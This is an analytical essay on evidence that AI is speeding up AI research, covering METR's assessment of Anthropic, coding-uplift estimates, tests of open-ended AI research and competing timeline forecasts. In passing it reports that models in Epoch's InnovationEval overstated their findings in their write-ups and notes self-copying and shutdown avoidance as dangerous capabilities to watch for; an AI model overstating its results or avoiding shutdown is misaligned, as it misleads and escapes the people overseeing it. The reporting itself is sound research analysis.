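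Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from a doubling of overall progress to the labour uplift it would require. Without extra compute, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and compute matter about equally in finding better algorithms, the uplift to labour has to be roughly the square of that. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates 4x to 9x when the acceleration starts and about 10x after several months of it. A 10x uplift is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work every day, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people, because large teams spend time coordinating.

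### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to infer from this increase how much more research each person was getting done.

Kwa found that if researchers divide their time sensibly and coding used to take half of it, the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work.

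| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same output. The eightfold increase rules out the case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, because code output could then at most double, however fast coding became.

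The close agreement between the rows is partly luck, because the formula is least sensitive to the elasticity when output rises about 7.4-fold. It is more sensitive to the share of time that coding used to take. If that share had been a third instead of half, an elasticity of 1 would give an uplift of only 2x.

The code may also be worth less than before. Kwa estimates a researcher uplift of 2.3x to 2.7x by assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers' finished work added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the researcher uplift to about 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa doubts that verbose code explains much of the recent growth, because code per person more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first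 of 2026, when AI was already writing most of it.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Anthropic calls its own eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Under the assumptions in the first table, a 2.5x uplift for researchers would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.3x. Kwa's calculation leaves out any help AI may give with work other than coding.

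### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use its models for free. The team did not get to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

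Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team said a speedup of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

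The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

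An unusually slow earlier period would have a similar effect. Suppose a company's score rose by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a 1.9x speedup. If the company had been having a bad year and its normal pace was 14 points, the speedup would be only about 1.4x.

Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. The newer internal models are inconsistent with that explanation, and adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

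The scores' implications for research are harder to judge. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which companies also train models on, and Anthropic's models are now close to the maximum score on many benchmarks. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The fourth, which gave models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because recent training had not focused on that setup. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

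### What the public cannot check

METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The hidden material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which readers would need to test how gains in coding carry over to overall progress. Anthropic withheld the details out of concern that they could help other developers go faster. The redactions do not necessarily favour one conclusion, since METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

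METR also disclosed facts that bear on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

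The assessment still shows that Anthropic's public statements left out some uncertainty. In August, the company told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa. METR calculated 1.97x from one indicator in that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

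### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It tentatively guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast.

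Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence.

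Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the redacted material, points out that 12x is close to the labour uplift of about 10x that a doubling would require. But anyone who finds a tenfold uplift hard to believe has reason to doubt METR's conclusion that AI caused a doubling. Under the assumptions in the first table, even a 20-fold gain in coding would make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast. To reach 1.7x, AI would have to help with much more than code, or the bottlenecks would have to be weaker than the table assumes.

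Extra compute for experiments could also account for the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers have more ideas to test, their company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute used for research. Suppose AI triples research labour and the company also triples research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress triples, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 1.8x. Allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

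On that account, AI may still be the reason Anthropic bought the chips. But an acceleration that needs more chips at every step will slow if the company cannot get them.

### Research without a clear answer

METR's assessment is strongest on tasks that a program can grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested tasks that a program cannot grade. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote, as they would for a leading conference.

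The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Those nine were too pessimistic about the engineering.

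The agents' judgement was much worse. One agent, asked how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data, tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. The other had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

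Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who defend the slow-diffusion view, are also among the project's authors. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different agent software produced similar failures. A larger question is whether AI companies need this kind of research, since Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier progress comes from open-ended research and how much from improving well-defined scores.

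Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), has a defined score but leaves the method open. It asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the technique.

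Epoch set a demanding standard by picking a published success and leaving out the ideas that human researchers tried and abandoned. A typical researcher with the same budget might also fall well short of 100%. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably replace an inventive research team, but weaker evidence about how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

Epoch also tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capability index.

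### Extrapolating the uplift

The AI Futures Project has a simple model for turning today's coding uplift into a date. It assumes that the extra speed from AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t ÷ d)

Here d is the doubling time in months. The time to reach a target is therefore

t = d × log₂((target − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

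The target is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in mid-2026 were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and a target of 20x. They give

t = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

which is about spring 2028. If the present uplift is 1.04x instead,

t = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 0.04) ≈ 44 months

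and the date moves to early 2030. The extra speed has to double between four and five more times, which adds almost two years.

The doubling time matters about as much:

| Doubling time | Starting from 2x | Starting from 1.04x |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 5 months | 21 months | 44 months |
| 10 months | 42 months | 89 months |

The 1.04x figure is METR's estimate for new recruits in its repeat trial. Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound because of the trial's selection effects. It also dates from late 2025, so using it for mid-2026 assumes no progress in between. However, the trial's interval includes 1x, which means no speedup. The model repeatedly doubles the speedup above 1x, so it would never reach the target from that starting point.

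The doubling time has a weaker basis than the trial. In surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated coding uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. The extra speed rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and then to five, partly out of deference to colleagues. The doubling time is still right if staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, but it is too short if they exaggerate more as they get used to AI. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

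### Which view each finding strains

METR's assessment challenges the slow-diffusion view more than any worker trial does. In their joint essay, both sides expected research to speed up "but not dramatically so" before strong AGI. A doubling within a year, mostly due to AI, would be hard to reconcile with that expectation. The assessment also surprised some people who take fast transformation seriously. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

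Proponents of slow diffusion can reply that scores rose on the kind of task they already expected AI to do well. They describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work, so they would expect the index to rise fast even as papers are rejected. They can also point to the lower estimate of 1.4x, the redactions, and the possible role of research compute. These replies are a reasonable defence of their main claim, about how fast society changes, but a weaker defence of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 position that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

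The tests of open-ended research are harder to explain for people who expect AI to take over research soon. Their best answer is that AI can speed up research long before it can do a whole project. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could already do the engineering, so a person with good judgement can choose the question and leave that work to them. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise weak papers, developers might also use them to train better judgement in AI. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad.

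The two sides disagree most about whether the speedup will compound. Cotra argues that if better models keep speeding up work on their successors, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Kwa adds that AI companies' compute is tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises research input by about 1.6x a year even without better AI. Tadepalli's argument is a reason for more caution, because researchers who work faster also need more compute to test their ideas.

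Suppose a reader thinks an assessment like METR's was 50% likely if the fast-transformation view is right and 20% likely if the slow-diffusion view is right, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Suppose the same reader thinks the failures in open-ended research were 60% likely under fast transformation and 90% likely under slow diffusion, a ratio of about 0.67. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.7, which would move someone from even odds to 63% for fast transformation. These probabilities are judgements, and a reader who could see the redacted evidence might choose very different ones.

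## Attempts to agree on a test in advance

Anyone who assigns probabilities after seeing a result can make the result fit almost any conclusion. To prevent this, researchers who disagree can use an *adversarial collaboration*, in which they design a test together and agree, before seeing the result, on what each outcome would mean. They need a measurable quantity on which their predictions differ, a threshold, a date and a judge. They should also list the explanations they will not accept afterwards.

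Experts forecast the result of METR's 2025 trial, but nobody had said in advance which result would count against fast transformation or slow diffusion.

### The workshop of July 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop in July 2025 that might have produced such a test. The participants, including Sayash Kapoor, Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two sides held strong and opposite views. According to the joint essay in Asterisk, they found none, which surprised them all.

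The two sides do disagree about later events. The *AI 2027* team thinks that within five years AI will plausibly stop making blunders on simple tasks such as booking a flight, and that within ten years it probably will. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The flight question could settle part of the dispute, but probably not before the 2030s.

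*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project that had a similar difficulty. It brought together people who were worried about AI catastrophe and people who were sceptical. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours each, and the two groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well. Yet the questions that would resolve by 2030 explained little of their disagreement about the risk by 2100. The groups expected one of the best of these questions to close the gap by only about 5%. The project was about catastrophe rather than the pace of change, but it suggests that more time at the CSET workshop might not have helped much.

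The sceptics in that project said real demonstrations would move them more than theoretical arguments. One of the strongest near-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown.

### What came of the promised metrics

At the end of the joint essay, the two sides said they were still working together on metrics to show in advance which of the two futures was coming. A year later, they do not appear to have published any. Each side has instead developed its own ways of tracking progress.

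Kapoor and Narayanan helped start CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduced it in April 2026 as a project to test AI regularly on long, messy, real-world tasks. In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The second was the test of open-ended research in which reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests with better models and agent software.

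CRUX is the closest thing to the promised metrics, but it is not a joint test. The accompanying paper, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), has 18 authors, none of whom wrote *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* team could still publish predictions before the next round, which would take little effort.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, reviews forecasts from a survey that AI Digest organised. Respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%. The AI companies' combined revenue was about twice what they expected. These questions had fixed dates and clear answers, but both sides already expected benchmark scores to rise. The AI Futures Project says the 2026 survey also includes questions about uplift,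 which is closer to what the two sides disagree about.

### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* team has also checked its own scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, gives each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1x means that events are on schedule, and 0.5x means that they are moving half as fast as in the scenario.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
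|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The team averaged the predictions by category and put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which the team considers less important than what AI can do.

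Uplift was one of the weakest areas, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start of the story. The team cites METR's 2025 trial as evidence on uplift but does not say how much the trial contributed to the lower estimate.

In an exchange at Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The objection is serious because the story depends on AI speeding up research, so accurate predictions about construction cannot make up for a large miss on uplift.

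*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the team thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Part of the increase from the team's earlier estimate may come from a change of method, because the team had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores.

Then in November the team concluded that AI's effect on research was ahead of the story. *AI 2027* had an uplift of 1.9x in algorithmic research by the end of 2026. If algorithms supply half of all progress, as the story assumes, then

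overall pace = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.9 = 1.45x

METR's assessment of Anthropic implies that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the scenario.

Uplift had gone from far behind schedule to ahead of it in nine months. AI had certainly improved, but some of the jump could have come from a change in how the team measured uplift. In February the team relied on a trial with open-source developers and a survey of Anthropic's staff, and in November it relied on an outside assessment of one company's progress.

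### Timelines that moved in both directions

The team's forecast timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened during 2026. The table gives the median dates forecast by the team's two best-known members. Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
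| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December forecasts came with a new model of AI progress. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. His new median for the Automated Coder, a slightly weaker system, was early 2032, so his timeline had clearly lengthened.

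The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April 2026 mainly to METR's time horizons, which were growing faster than the team had assumed. Productivity trials had little to do with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability. After seeing Anthropic's Opus 4.6, he lowered that to one year.

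In August, the AI Futures Project made coding uplift its preferred starting point for forecasts, drawing partly on METR's repeat trial, but its forecasts barely changed.

METR's assessment of Anthropic had a much larger effect. Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and in their November update they call the assessment the biggest single reason. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

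To update the model, the team ran it with many different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In the median remaining run, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. That date is fragile because it comes from runs the team had considered very unlikely, and the team could not establish why its model had been wrong. Also requiring the runs to show a speedup of only 1.2x in May moves the date later. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

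The forecasts now depend heavily on an assessment that the public can only partly check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position has a financial interest in how fast people think it is progressing, though this does not show that METR's estimate is wrong.

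### What would change the slow-diffusion authors' minds

In a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement (AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). This condition is broader than strong AGI within a decade.

This is hard to reconcile with the guide to AI as Normal Technology that he and Kapoor published in September 2025. They wrote that their main argument would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. The two statements could be consistent if self-improvement in a laboratory would refute the view only if it also caused a sudden change in society, but a test would then need a definition of "sudden".

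The test also needs a definition of recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said in the keynote that a company could use the term for an AI that tries many small changes to its own design and keeps those that work. He compares this to existing methods of automatic tuning. At the other extreme, the term could mean AI that replaces the creativity of the worldwide community of AI researchers. Proponents of fast transformation might announce success when AI meets the first definition, while proponents of slow diffusion wait for it to meet the second.

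Narayanan made a more specific prediction in a September 2026 note. He expects no discontinuity even if AI does 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs, because people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. This prediction could be shown wrong only if he names some of that work in advance. Otherwise, anything people still do could count as work between tasks.

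Critics have argued that the normal-technology view can fit any outcome. A reader commenting on *AI as Normal Technology* asked what would refute it if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, can all count as normal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is an odd word for a future Narayanan has described, in which chief executives could hand most big decisions to AI.

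The charge is fair against the framework itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say its core is a causal account of how AI affects society and does not include any specific impact. They call this "a very weak claim" and accept that many readers find it almost tautological. But their forecasts are stronger, so a test should target those. If firms fully reorganised around AI in five years, the forecast that this takes decades would be wrong, however one defines "normal".

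Proponents of the fast-transformation view could also explain away a failed forecast. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. The condition is reasonable, because a forecast about technology should not fail just because a government intervenes. But if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the team could blame almost any delay at an AI company on a deliberate slowdown. To prevent this, it would need to say in advance how long a pause, or how large a cut in compute, would cancel the forecast.

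### Putting numbers on results beforehand

An example with invented figures shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose both sides agree on the following probabilities before seeing any results.

| Result | Probability if fast transformation is right | Probability if slow diffusion is right | Likelihood ratio | Belief in fast transformation, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives developers an uplift of 1.2x | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 47% |
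| The pace of AI research doubles for a full year | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
| It does not double | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 36% |

The developer trial shifts the reader's probability by only three percentage points. The research result shifts it by 33 points if the pace doubles and by 14 if it does not. If the reader sees both the 1.2x uplift and the doubling, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.875 × 5 ≈ 4.4, which gives a probability of 81%. It would take 12 independent trials, each with a 1.2x uplift, to cancel one doubling.

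Writing the probabilities down in advance prevents either side from changing them to suit the result. Using the same figures, suppose the pace doubles and proponents of slow diffusion then say they had always given this a probability of 0.4, not 0.1. The ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, and the reader ends up 56% confident in fast transformation instead of 83%. If the pace does not double, proponents of fast transformation could likewise lower their probability from 0.5 to 0.2, which would leave the reader at 47% instead of 36%.

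### Candidate tests

The next table lists five suggested tests. "Own" marks a prediction that a view's proponents have made, and "inferred" marks one that seems to follow from their view. The thresholds are also suggestions, and neither side has endorsed them.

| Test | Fast-transformation prediction | Slow-diffusion prediction | Threshold | Excuses to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-level trial of AI with reorganisation | Modest gains before strong AGI (inferred) | Adaptation takes decades (own), so early gains are modest (inferred) | Output per worker rises by more than half within two years | "These firms were unusually easy to change" |
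| Open-ended research by AI agents | Agents match good researchers by the end of 2027 (inferred from own forecast) | People still have to supply the judgement (inferred) | Reviewers who don't know the author accept agents' papers as often as people's | "The agents had poor software"; "the questions were too easy to check" |
| Experts' gains from newer models | Gains grow until AI alone beats experts who use AI (inferred) | Experts who use AI can stay ahead (own) | AI alone does whole jobs better | "The experts needed more practice"; "the jobs were too simple" |
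| Pace of AI research | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (own), with the pace still rising (inferred) | Faster, but not dramatically, before strong AGI (own) | Twice the earlier pace for a full year, after allowing for extra compute | "Companies held back"; "only checkable tasks sped up" |
| Growth in output per hour | Possibly 5% a year or more by the mid-2030s (inferred) | Up to about 3% a year (inferred) | Above 5% for three years in a row before 2036 | "Regulation delayed it"; "it was a construction boom" |

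The first threshold comes from Narayanan's division of software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining the product. In his keynote he said that AI speeds up only the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. If that is right and each project needs all three parts, even instant coding would raise output by at most half, since 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 1.5. A larger gain across a group of software firms would show that AI or reorganisation had also sped up the other two parts. A smaller gain would hardly count against fast transformation, which does not depend on ordinary firms changing quickly.

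For open-ended research, both sides would have to restate their predictions before a test. Narayanan has conceded that AI might soon overcome its current weaknesses in creativity and judgement, so a success would count less against him than it would have a year ago. A failure in 2028 would count strongly against the *AI 2027* team's latest forecast, but less against a fast-transformation forecast with later dates.

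Of the tests in the invented example, the one on research pace separates the views best, but it has two problems. In 2025 the *AI 2027* team also signed the forecast that research would not speed up dramatically before strong AGI, so a doubling would contradict what both sides said then. Narayanan also argues that true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If he will not accept any current measure, the two sides could ask experts to judge a year's discoveries several years later, though the answer might come too late to be useful.

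Secrecy is another obstacle, but agreeing on a threshold in advance could reduce it. An auditor with access to a company's records could publish the method beforehand and later report only whether the pace had doubled. Competitors would learn much less from that than from details of algorithms and bottlenecks. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, and the company would have to promise not to block an unwelcome result.
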